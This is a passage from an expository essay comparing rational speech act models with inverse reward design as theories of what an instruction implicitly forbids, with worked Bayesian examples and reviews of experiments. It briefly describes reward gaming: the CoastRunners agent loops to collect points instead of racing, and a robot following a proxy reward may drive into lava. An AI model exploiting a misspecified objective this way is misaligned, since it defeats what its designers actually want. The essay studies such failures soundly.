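# Rational speech act models and inverse reward design as theories of what a request forbids

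## Instructions and rewards as evidence of what someone wants

Rational speech act models and inverse reward design are two families of computational models that treat what a person specifies as evidence of what that person wants. Researchers in cognitive science and linguistics use rational speech act models to explain how listeners infer what a speaker meant from the words of an utterance. Inverse reward design, which comes from artificial intelligence research, applies much the same reasoning to a reward function, the scoring rule a designer writes so that a machine can rank outcomes. Treating the specification as evidence matters most for what the person left out, because nobody who gives an instruction lists every way of carrying it out that they would object to.

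Suppose a dispatcher tells a courier to go to the depot, and the quickest route runs through somebody's private garden. She didn't rule out the garden, so a courier who climbed the fence would have done what she asked, but she would probably still be unhappy about it. If she intended the courier to stay out of the garden but didn't say so, that is an implied prohibition. But she may never have thought of the garden, in which case the shortcut is an unanticipated means, and it is less clear what she intended about it, if anything.

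*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the machine version. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to drive to a target quickly, and expects only grass and dirt on the way. She writes a reward function that favours short routes and keeps the robot off the grass where possible. The robot is then used somewhere with lava. Alice's function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises it may drive straight in. Her function is the proxy reward. The true reward is the function that would express what she wants in every environment, including those with lava.

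Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the proxy as an observation about what Alice wants, made in a particular context, rather than as the definition of what she wants. The context is the training environment, the world of grass and dirt that she had in mind. In that world, a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava produces the same driving as one with no penalty, so her omission of the penalty is no evidence that she does not mind lava.

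Real designers make such omissions. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but their agent looped in place collecting points.

Philosophers had noticed the same gap in ordinary orders. In a note in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone asks him to show the children a game, he teaches them gaming with dice, and the person protests that they did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order, but he does not answer. The protest seems fair even if the speaker had never thought about dice. A little later he compares a rule to a sign-post, which does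 not show whether to keep to the road, take the footpath or go across country, and he remarks that the sign-post is in order if it serves its purpose under normal circumstances. The main question about both families of models is whether, in abnormal circumstances such as the lava case, they imply that the unanticipated means is unwanted or only that the speaker's words leave the matter open.

### Grice on what a speaker leaves unsaid

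Rational speech act models build on the philosopher H. P. Grice's theory of unstated meaning. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice argued that talk is normally cooperative. His cooperative principle is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner).

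Listeners can infer a lot by assuming that a speaker is following Grice's conversational maxims. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver infers that it is open, or at least may be. This unstated meaning is called an implicature. Requests work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of "Could you close the door?", which has the form of a question, but which people answer by closing the door.

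The most important example for the later models is the word "some". People who hear that some of the apples are red usually conclude that not all of them are, even though the sentence would still be true if every apple were red. The inference depends on the alternatives, the other things the speaker could have said, because a speaker who meant "all" could have said so. The speaker can also easily cancel the inference. Goodman and Frank (2016) point out in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that a speaker can say that some of the students passed the exam and add "indeed, all of them did" without contradicting herself.

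Grice wrote his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, but immediately said this was too narrow because the scheme should also cover directing what other people do. His analogies come from practical work. For example, if you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six.

An unanticipated means fits awkwardly into Grice's definition, because a speaker can implicate something only if she thinks the hearer can work it out. A dispatcher who never pictured the garden cannot have expected the courier to work out anything about it in particular. She may have implicated something more general, such as that he should go by an ordinary route, which would rule out the garden. But it is hard to establish that she conveyed this rather than "stay within the law" or "don't annoy the neighbours". Grice allowed for such cases, holding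 that the implicature is indeterminate when several explanations would each make sense of the speaker's behaviour and the list of them is open.

### Bayes' rule

Grice offered no way of putting numbers on these inferences. The computational models do it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. One starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, and dividing by the total so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. For a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$:

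$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the courier from the earlier example initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the dispatcher minds about the garden. He knows that she is aware of the garden, that she would warn him off it 60% of the time if she minded, and that she would never warn him if she did not. She says only "go to the depot". The likelihood of this bare instruction is 0.4 if she minds and 1 if she does not. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.32 and 0.20, so the posterior probability that she minds is 0.32/0.52, or about 62%. Her silence about the garden makes it somewhat more likely that she finds it acceptable.

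Now suppose she has never noticed the garden. She would use the same words whether or not she would mind, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior stays at 80%. The courier still has a good reason to keep out, but it comes entirely from what he already believed about dispatchers and gardens.

Even in the version where she knows about the garden, the courier still thinks it more likely than not that she minds, because the prior outweighs the evidence. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) make the same point about reference to objects in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*. A listener with a strong enough prior that the speaker means one object can still favour it when the speaker's choice of word points to another.

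### Environments, features and policies

Reward design also needs a description of the environment in which the agent acts, usually a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from one state to another, partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest total reward on average.

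Designers rarely assign a number to every state by hand. They pick features, measurable properties of a state or a route, and give each feature a weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward for a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum,

$$r(\xi; w) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists how much of each feature the route contains and $w$ lists the weights. In one of their experiments the proxy gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A route that crosses five squares of dirt and one of grass on its way to the target scores 0.5 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.3.

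"Inverse Reward Design" adds lava to the list of features in its simpler tests. No route in the training environment contains lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. Each training route gets the same score whether that weight is −100 or +100. Both weights therefore lead to the same policy, and Alice could test the robot there for a week without seeing a difference between them.

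### Two lineages

The speech models descend from Grice by way of the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which one player knows something and chooses a signal, and the other has to guess from it what the first player knows. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned such a game into an experiment. They showed people a few shapes, told them that a speaker had used a single word such as "blue", and had them bet on which shape the speaker meant. To measure the prior, which is how much each shape stands out, they had a separate group bet after being told that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word. For the likelihood, they assumed that speakers prefer words that fit fewer of the shapes. The prior alone had a correlation of only 0.19 with the listeners' bets. Combining the prior and likelihood by Bayes' rule gave predictions that correlated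 with the bets at 0.99, or 0.87 with the predictions of 0 and 100 left out. The fit is close, but the task was very simple, with one word to interpret and every candidate in view.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker in the basic model weighs truth, informativeness and economy of effort, which correspond fairly directly to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. This version lacks Relevance, which modellers have to add by specifying a topic of conversation.

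The second lineage began with a question about animals, which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. They asked which reward function would be best to give an agent, meaning the one that leads that agent to the highest expected score on a separate measure, called fitness, across a range of environments. In one simulation, the agent gained fitness only while it was not hungry, and it could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that did better than the best purely fitness-based function also penalised thirst, although drinking itself added no fitness. So the best reward function to give an agent can differ from what the designer cares about, even when nobody has made a mistake.

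Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept this separation but gave it a different cause. For Singh and colleagues, the two can differ because the agent has limits, whereas in inverse reward design the proxy differs from the true reward because the designer overlooks things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then inferred the true reward from the proxy and the training environment. They call the speaker in models of pragmatic language "directly analogous" to the reward designer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) made the connection formal in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat an instruction and a proxy reward as two cases of a person choosing from a set of options based on what they want, and they state that the language case is equivalent to the rational speech act model.

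Both lines of research are still active. *RDA* (2026) restates the reward design problem as finding a reward function from which an agent learns behaviour that satisfies a given instruction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the agent does not know the true reward, and that this reward is too complex to write down exactly. It also assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment the agent will face, which formalises Alice's ignorance of the lava.

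*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) draws on both lines of research to study physical objects. Participants placed identical-looking keys on trays to show another person which door each key opened. A model of a designer who anticipates the user's inferences correlated with the placements at 0.954, against 0.316 for a model that only minimises walking distance. The gain was small for predicting what users concluded (0.949 against 0.906), so distance alone predicts most of their conclusions.

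### Unwanted, unknown, to be avoided

When a speaker doesn't mention a particular means of doing what she asks, a listener might conclude that it is unwanted, meaning she would prefer him not to use it, or that its value is unknown, because nothing she specified shows whether she would welcome it or object. He might also conclude that he should avoid it. That is a claim about what to do, and it can be right whether he thinks the means is unwanted or can't tell.

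People seem to distinguish between options a speaker doesn't want and options the speaker doesn't know about. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, Bohn and Frank (2025) showed 40 adults a cartoon animal standing between two tables. One table held two unfamiliar objects, and the other held only a duplicate of one of them. The animal turned to the table with two objects and asked for something by a made-up name. If it had wanted the duplicated object, it could have made that clear by turning to the other table, so a listener should pick the object without a duplicate. People did so 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 51% when a barrier hid the single object from the animal, and 45% when that object appeared only after the request. The 67% is uncertain, since the same condition gave about 80% in an earlier experiment. Still,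 when the animal could not have known about the alternative, people showed no consistent view of which object it wanted.

The lava case has the same structure. Alice did not know about lava, and the robot cannot infer from her proxy how much weight to give it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot avoid lava with a separate step, risk-averse planning, which picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the plausible reward functions. They concede that the same caution would keep the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

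The courier who stays out of the garden may believe that the dispatcher objects to his crossing it, or he may not know and prefer not to risk it. The two cases look the same to an observer until the road is closed and the detour takes an hour. Then the courier who doesn't know has a good reason to call the dispatcher and ask.

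## How the rational speech act model reads what was left unsaid

The rational speech act model applies Bayes' rule to a speaker's choice of words. The likelihood is based on the assumption that she picks words for their effect on a listener. But that listener may be reasoning about her too, and this could continue forever, so the modellers start from an imaginary listener who takes words literally.

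### The three layers

This first layer is the literal listener, $L_0$. Write $s$ for a possible state of affairs and $u$ for an utterance, and let $[\![u]\!](s)$ be 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. Then

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\,P(s).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so we still have to divide the results by their total, as in Bayes' rule. The literal listener rules out the states in which the utterance is false and leaves the odds among the others unchanged.

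The second layer is a speaker, $S_1$, who knows the true state and wants the literal listener to arrive at it without too much effort on her part:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,U(u,s)\big), \qquad U(u,s) = \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u).$$

The first part of the utility $U$ is informativeness, which rises with the probability the literal listener gives to the true state after hearing the utterance. If the utterance is false, that probability is zero, so its utility is minus infinity and the speaker never uses it. $C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance. *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2014) assumes only that longer utterances have a higher cost. The rationality parameter β controls how reliably the speaker picks the utterance with the highest utility. When β is near zero, she chooses almost at random among the true utterances, and as β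 grows she settles on the best one.

The third layer is the pragmatic listener, $L_1$, who hears the utterance and works backwards to the state that would have made the speaker choose it:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid s).$$

When β is 1, each utterance's weight is the probability the literal listener assigns to the true state, multiplied by $e^{-C(u)}$, so a cost of ln 2 halves the weight.

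Bergen and colleagues apply these layers to "some" and "all". Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that all of the apples are red and that only some of them are. Both words have an utterance cost of zero, and β is 1. A literal listener who hears "some" still assigns 1/2 to each state, since "some" is true in both. A speaker who sees that all the apples are red gives "all" a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/2, so she says "some" one time in three. A speaker who sees a mixture always has to say "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares these probabilities, 1/3 and 1, and lowers the probability that all the apples are red from 1/2 to 1/4.

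More rounds of reasoning lower the probability of "all" to 1/6 and then 1/8. Making the speaker more reliable has a larger effect. With β at 5, a single round lowers the probability to about 3%. In this model, the strength of the "not all" inference therefore depends on how carefully the listener thinks the speaker chooses her words.

Scontras and colleagues suggest a way to separate what the words contributed from what the listener already believed. They start with the probability the pragmatic listener assigns to a state and subtract the probability he would assign if he took the utterance literally. A positive difference means that the utterance pragmatically conveys the state, and a negative one means that it implicates that the state is false. For "some", the difference for the all-red state is 1/4 minus 1/2, which is negative, as expected, because "some" implicates "not all".

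### The courier's calculation

The courier's problem can go through the same layers. What follows is an invented illustration, with numbers that keep the sums simple. Either any route is fine with the dispatcher, or she wants him to keep to the road, and he starts out thinking these equally likely. She can say "go to the depot", which fits both states and costs nothing. Or she can add "by any route" or "by road only", each of which fits one state and costs ln 2. Again β is 1. (The model's speaker wants the courier to have correct beliefs about her wishes, although a real dispatcher presumably cares more about where he goes.)

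After the bare instruction, the literal listener gives each state a probability of 1/2, so the instruction's weight is 1/2 in either state. The longer instruction would make him certain, but its cost halves its weight, also to 1/2. The speaker is therefore equally likely to use either instruction, whatever she wants. The courier learns nothing from hearing the bare one, and his probability for "road only" stays at 1/2.

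The result changes if some of the alternatives are missing. If the dispatcher fills in a form whose only box is marked "any route" and leaves that box blank, the courier has some reason to think she wants him on the road. If the only box is marked "road only", leaving it blank suggests that he may take any route.

| Additions available to the dispatcher | Chance of the bare instruction if any route is fine | Chance of the bare instruction if she wants road only | Courier's probability for "road only" |
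|---|---|---|---|
| "by any route" and "by road only" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "by any route" | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| "by road only" | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

So the same four words can be evidence for the garden, against it, or neither, depending on what else the courier thinks she might have said.

A dispatcher who never thought of the garden had neither addition in mind, so the last row applies to her. It gives 1/2, as the top row does, but it does so for any costs and any β, because the courier keeps his prior. The top row's 1/2 depends on the two additions having equal costs, and if "by any route" cost ln 4 instead, "road only" would fall to 3/7. The courier also kept his prior when it was 80% and she had not noticed the garden. Scontras and colleagues' difference is zero in that case, since he is fairly confident that she would object but nothing in her instruction conveyed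 it.

Comparing a request with its alternatives therefore gives no evidence about whether the speaker forbids a means she didn't anticipate, so the listener is left with the prior. If the courier isn't sure whether she noticed the garden, her silence is some evidence, but weaker than if the courier knew she had. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that she noticed it, and that "by road only" is the one addition that would then have occurred to her. Her silence lowers the probability of "road only" from 50% to about 47%.

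Her wording can still matter indirectly. If she had said "get there however you can", the courier might conclude that the delivery was urgent, and he may know that people with urgent deliveries put up with more. But any conclusion he then drew about gardens would rest on what he knows about people, because she didn't choose the phrase with the garden in mind.

But speakers may take things for granted without thinking about them. In *Now that you mention it*, Franke and de Jager (2008) model this in decisions and conversation. Their agents attend to only some of the possibilities, but can hold "assumptions", implicit beliefs about propositions they are unaware of. The model also includes a rule for what changes when an agent becomes aware of something. In this sense, a dispatcher could have assumed that the courier would stay on the road. That seems to describe many real cases well, and it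 means the courier can be right or wrong about what she assumed. However, her choice of words doesn't help him work it out.

### The symmetry problem

The cancelling in the top row of the table is a version of what linguists call the symmetry problem. "Some" has two stronger alternatives, "all" and "some but not all". If a speaker who doesn't say "all" suggests that not all the apples are red, then a speaker who doesn't say "some but not all" should suggest that all of them are. When the model penalizes neither alternative, a speaker looking at a mixture says "some" only one time in three, the same as a speaker looking at all-red apples, so the pragmatic listener goes back to giving each possibility a probability of 1/2.

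Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, set out the general form. Let A and B be two relevant facts. "A and B" and "A and not B" both say more than "A". A speaker who knew whether each fact held and cared only about informativeness would always use one of the longer sentences, so a listener who heard plain "A" would have to conclude that she didn't know about B. But people who hear "Adam did" in reply to a question about which of four friends went to a show tend to conclude that the others did not. To produce this exhaustive reading, something must break the symmetry between "A and B" and "A and not B".

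The traditional answer is to restrict the alternatives, so that "A and B" counts as an alternative and "A and not B" does not. Bergen and colleagues describe a theory of this kind in which a fixed set of operations generates the alternatives. Fox and Katzir (2020) observe in *Notes on iterated rationality models of scalar implicatures* that linguists have often derived these inferences from logical relations among the alternatives, without considering how probable anyone thinks those alternatives are.

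Bergen and colleagues break the symmetry by assigning longer utterances a higher cost. "Some but not all" is longer than "all", so a speaker is less likely to use it, and its absence is weaker evidence that it is false. If its cost is ln 4 and that of "all" is zero, hearing "some" lowers the probability that all the apples are red from 1/2 to 1/3. Raising the cost further brings the probability towards the 1/4 of the original calculation. Cremers and colleagues point out that leaving an utterance out of the model amounts to giving it an infinite cost. The advantage of using cost is that a modeller can allow any grammatical sentence as an alternative without deciding in advance which ones count.

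Utterance cost is much less useful to the courier. "By any route" and "by road only" are both three words long. A slightly wordier permission would shift the inference one way and a wordier prohibition would shift it the other, but it is hard to believe that the length of two phrases reflects the dispatcher's view of the garden. And if she never considered either phrase, their lengths are irrelevant.

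Prior beliefs can also break the symmetry. Cremers and colleagues imagine a couple, Mary and Peter, who nearly always go out together. Someone asks who came to the party. If both came, the speaker can just say "Mary", which is shorter than "Mary and Peter" and almost as informative, because the listener will assume that Peter came too. If Mary came alone, "Mary" would mislead the listener, so the speaker has a strong reason to add "but not Peter". With a strong enough prior, the basic model therefore predicts that a listener who hears only "Mary" becomes even surer that Peter came. Cremers and colleagues call this an anti-exhaustive reading.

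This mechanism could produce an implied prohibition. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that everyone, including the literal listener, gives an 80% chance that a dispatcher wants couriers to stay on the road, and that both additions are available at an utterance cost of ln 2. A dispatcher who wants the road can rely on that expectation and say nothing, while one who doesn't mind has reason to say so. The bare instruction therefore raises the pragmatic listener's estimate from 80% to about 90%. If the literal listener starts from equal odds instead, as Scontras and colleagues usually assume, the estimate stays at 80%. Many ordinary prohibitions plausibly work like this, and people have to spell out permission instead. But the increase to 90% depends on the dispatcher having weighed the additions.

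It is also uncertain whether people make this inference. Cremers and colleagues compared nine versions of the model with data on how people produce and interpret such sentences. Participants gave exhaustive readings, which prior beliefs could influence, but no anti-exhaustive ones. Speakers' choice of message did depend on the priors, as the framework predicts. The best-fitting models had the exhaustive reading built into the meaning of the sentence. That favours the grammatical approach described in *Reference games and the nature of exhaustification* (Asherov, Fox and Katzir, 2021), on which sentences can contain a silent counterpart of "only". These results concern statements such as "Mary came", and people may interpret instructions differently, but they are still a reason to be cautious about the step from 80% to 90%.

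### Permission that forbids

Permission is a closer match for instructions, because the listener wants to know what he may do. "You may take an apple or a pear" normally gives the listener a choice between the two, although in standard logic it does not follow that he may take an apple. *Free choice disjunction as a rational speech act* (Champollion, Alsop and Grosu, 2019) explains the inference by the risk that the listener would hear a simpler sentence as a prohibition. Someone who hears "you may take a pear" might reasonably think that the apples are forbidden.

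The basic model can't produce the free choice inference. The sentence with "or" rules out less than its alternatives do, so whatever the speaker permits, some other sentence is a better choice. Champollion and colleagues therefore allow each sentence two readings. On the weak reading, "you may take a pear" leaves open whether apples are allowed. On the strict reading, it means the listener may take a pear and nothing else under discussion. The speaker does not know which reading the listener will adopt.

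In the model by Champollion and colleagues, the listener considers five states. He may be allowed only an apple, only a pear, either one but not both, any number, or only the two together. The speaker can say "you may take an apple", "you may take a pear", "you may take an apple or a pear", or "you may take an apple and a pear". Champollion and colleagues set β at 100, so the speaker nearly always picks the best sentence, and they treat all five states as equally likely.

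A listener hears "you may take a pear". A speaker who allows only a pear would choose this sentence on both readings. A speaker who allows either fruit but not both would choose it only on the weak reading, and then only half the time, because "you may take an apple" would do just as well. Adding each speaker's probabilities of choosing the sentence across the two readings gives 2 for the first speaker and 1/2 for the second. The listener therefore assigns a probability of 0.8 to "only a pear" and 0.2 to "either but not both". He thinks the apple is probably forbidden, though the speaker never mentioned apples.

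The word "or" removes that inference. If the speaker allows either fruit, both single-fruit sentences are false on the strict reading, so she has a reason to use the longer sentence. If she allows only a pear, she has no such reason, because "you may take a pear" is true on both readings. A listener who hears "an apple or a pear" can therefore rule out the states in which only one kind of fruit is allowed. He divides his belief equally between "either but not both" and "any number". The inference is weaker when the speaker is less reliable, and at β = 2 the listener assigns the two free-choice states a combined probability of only 70%.

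Whether he may take both fruits is a separate question, and the model handles it as it did the courier's case. A speaker who permits any number and a speaker who permits only one are equally likely to say "an apple or a pear", so the sentence does not distinguish between them. When Champollion and colleagues raise the prior for "any number" to 75% and divide the rest equally among the other states, the listener's probability for it rises to 92%, but only because the sentence eliminates every state except these two. "Any number" remains twelve times as likely as "either but not both", as it was before he heard the sentence.

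The framework can therefore derive an implied prohibition from words that contain none. It does so under two conditions, neither of which holds for a means the speaker didn't anticipate. The first is that the modellers supply the strict reading, which they motivate with the unspoken "only" of the grammatical approach. That "only" excludes just the alternatives under discussion. The second is that speaker and listener both know the full set of alternatives. If the table also holds a banana that the speaker hasn't seen, none of the five states specifies whether the listener may take it, and neither reading of "you may take a pear" covers it.

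### Whether people reason this way

The best-known evidence for the model comes from reference games such as Frank and Goodman's. In one example, a speaker sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and says "blue". If she had meant the circle, she could have said "circle", which fits only one object, so the blue square is the better guess. With equal priors and β at 1, the model gives it a probability of 0.6. Of the 745 participants in Frank and Goodman's final sample, 206 played the speaker, 276 judged which object stood out, and 263 played the listener. The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and also closely matched the listeners' responses.

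Later work supported other parts of the framework. Goodman and Frank review experiments in which listeners took account of how much money a message required, or how much time the speaker needed to type it on an on-screen keyboard. They also discuss children, who often accept that "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all of them did. One explanation is that children do not yet connect "some" with "all". Three-year-olds show signs of drawing similar inferences in games where the alternatives are objects in plain view. That would fit the courier calculation, in which the result depends on which alternatives come to mind.

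The most serious challenge to the reference-game evidence comes from *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* by Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021). They noticed that Frank and Goodman had not compared the model with anything simpler. In about a third of the original trials, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, no amount of reasoning could have identified the object. Reasoning about the speaker picked out a single object in only about 17%. Sikos and colleagues built a rival model, a literal listener that uses the words' meanings and how much each object stands out, but not the speaker's reasons for choosing the word.

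In their first experiment, with 3,374 participants and 24 conditions, the rival model's predictions correlated slightly better with listeners' choices, at 0.89 against 0.87 for the rational speech act model. Without the predictions of 0% and 100%, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52. Given a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, the rational speech act model predicts that listeners who read "blue" will favour the blue boot, because a speaker who wanted the mitt could have said "mitt", but listeners split 49 to 51 between the two blue objects.

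People playing the speaker behaved much more as the model predicts. When the blue mitt was the target, 94% of them called it "mitt". So speakers could see which word was more informative, but listeners didn't seem to take that into account.

Two further experiments gave mixed results. Listeners who read "blue" now chose the boot 64% and 61% of the time, which suggests that the earlier even split was a fluke. When they read "boot", they showed no such preference, and in the last experiment they significantly favoured the wrong object, the green boot. Participants found that experiment's story, in which the listener had to help disarm a bomb, more engaging, but it did not make them more pragmatic. Across the three experiments, Sikos and colleagues found evidence of pragmatic reasoning in only two of the 24 conditions, both with colour words. The model does not explain the difference between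 colours and shapes.

They also showed that a model can fit well for the wrong reason. In some trials there were two identical blue boots and one blue mitt, and the word was "blue". A listener reasoning about the speaker should choose a boot, since a speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", but 79% of listeners chose the mitt, which stood out. The rational speech act model still fitted these trials closely, because the measured prior favoured the mitt strongly enough to outweigh the model's reasoning about the speaker. With a flat prior, its predictions for trials of this type correlated with the choices at −0.99.

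The rival model may be less simple than it looks. Its prior comes from people's guesses about what an unintelligible speaker meant, and Sikos and colleagues acknowledge that those guesses may already involve some reasoning about speakers. Participants also saw only one trial each, so they had little chance to learn what the game was about.

In a second study, *Speak before you listen*, the same team (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) gave 120 people a series of trials as both speaker and listener. Only participants who played the speaker first reliably chose the object that the model favours, and practice alone made no difference. Among those participants, the ones who had been more informative as speakers were also more pragmatic as listeners. So people seem able to reason this way, but many don't start until they have had to choose the words themselves.

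What a listener infers also depends on who the speaker is. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, told participants that a message came from either an adult or a four-year-old. Some features had no message. A red square, for example, could only be called "red", while a red triangle could be called "red" or "triangle". Participants were much more likely to read an ambiguous "red" as the square when they thought an adult had sent it. Mayn and colleagues model this with a listener who is unsure whether the speaker chooses the best message or just any true one, and who can therefore misjudge the speaker.

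They also found large differences between individuals. In her dissertation, Mayn reports that logical reasoning and the ability to reason about other people's mental states predict who draws these inferences, while working memory does not.

The evidence against the recursive step matters most when the alternatives carry information, as with a blank box on a form. In those cases the pragmatic and literal listeners reach different conclusions, and real listeners often behave like the literal one. The two models agree about a garden the dispatcher never thought of, so it doesn't matter there which one describes the courier better.

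## How inverse reward design infers the true objective from a written reward

An agent that uses inverse reward design interprets a reward function much as the pragmatic listener interprets an utterance, by working backwards from what the designer wrote to what she probably wanted. But Alice, the engineer from the lava example, writes a reward function to make her robot behave well rather than to give it correct beliefs, and she judges its behaviour only in the training environment.

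### The reward design problem and its inverse

Alice has what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a reward design problem. It consists of the true reward, the training environment, the proxy rewards she could write, and an agent model, which gives the probability of each route the agent might take under a given proxy. She wants to pick the proxy that leads the agent to the highest true reward. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) add in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly. She can recognise good driving but has to turn that intuition into numbers.

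The definition comes from Singh and colleagues, though they considered a whole range of environments and Alice has only one in mind.

In the inverse problem, the agent infers the true reward. It knows which proxy Alice wrote, which others she could have written, what the training environment was like and how she expected an agent to respond to each proxy. Knowing the training environment is a strong assumption. The possible true rewards can differ from the possible proxies. For example, in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) let the designer write only simple weighted sums, though what she wants may be more complicated.

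### The likelihood and the posterior

The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better its results in the training environment, as measured by the true reward. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights in the proxy, $w^*$ for the weights in the true reward and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. The agent model $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ is the probability that the agent takes route $\xi$. The likelihood is then

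$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big).$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average true reward of the routes the agent takes when it follows the proxy, so the proxy affects the formula only through the behaviour it produces. The rationality parameter is β, as in the speech act model.

Let $\phi_v$ stand for the average features of the routes that proxy $v$ produces in training. For a candidate true reward $w$, Bayes' rule gives

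$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_{\tilde w}\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \sum_{v}\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_{v}\big).$$

The sum $\tilde Z(w)$ runs over every proxy that Alice could have written, and becomes an integral if the weights can take any value. Dividing by it turns the score of the proxy she wrote into a probability. It also prevents the agent from favouring a candidate true reward just because it gives every route a high reward. Such a candidate gives Alice's proxy a high score, but it gives all the other proxies high scores too, so her choice is no evidence for it.

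### The designer as a speaker

Each part of the model has a counterpart in the rational speech act model.

| Rational speech act model | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Designer |
| State of affairs that the speaker knows | True reward |
| Utterance | Proxy reward |
| Other utterances she could have chosen | Set of possible proxies |
| Literal listener | Agent model, which follows the proxy as written |
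| Informativeness minus cost | Expected true reward in the training environment |
| Pragmatic listener | Agent that infers the true reward |

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* describes both columns using a set of options and a "grounding" function that maps each option to behaviour. A proxy maps to whatever the agent would do with it in training, and a sentence taken literally maps to all the routes consistent with it, each equally likely. The paper also warns that an agent can be wrong about a set of options it never observes, and will then make worse inferences about the reward. The agent usually doesn't observe the set of proxies that Alice might have written.

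The two models differ in the speaker's goal. The dispatcher in the courier's calculation wanted the courier to have correct beliefs about her wishes. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) make the speaker care about the listener's rewards instead. They point out that when the speaker knows which situation the listener is in, her goal is the same as the reward designer's.

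Inverse reward design also has no cost term, so Alice can write −10 for lava as easily as 0. In the courier's case, the effort of adding a phrase could decide whether the dispatcher's silence counted as permission or prohibition. The result for lava depends instead on what the training environment contained.

### Grass and lava

An invented example shows how the posterior works. Grass has a true weight of −1 or +1, and lava has a true weight of −10, 0 or +5. The agent's prior gives all six combinations equal probability, and Alice could write any of them as her proxy. The training environment has no lava and two paths, one across grass and one along dirt. The dirt path is worth 0 whatever the weights. Alice writes −1 for grass and 0 for lava. The agent always takes the path with the higher reward, and β is 2.

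Three of the six proxies penalise grass and lead the agent to take the dirt path. The other three lead it across the grass. If Alice dislikes grass, the dirt path is worth 0 to her and the grass path −1, so each proxy that leads to the dirt path has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. The probability of the proxy she wrote is then 1/(3 + 3 × 0.14), or about 0.29. If she likes grass, each proxy that leads to the grass path has a weight of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and the probability drops to 1/(3 + 3 × 7.4), or about 0.04. The posterior probability that she dislikes grass is therefore 0.29/(0.29 + 0.04), or about 0.88.

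No path in training had lava on it, so the true lava weight did not affect the calculation, and each possible lava weight keeps its prior probability of 1/3. The zero Alice wrote for lava therefore carries no information about whether she minds lava.

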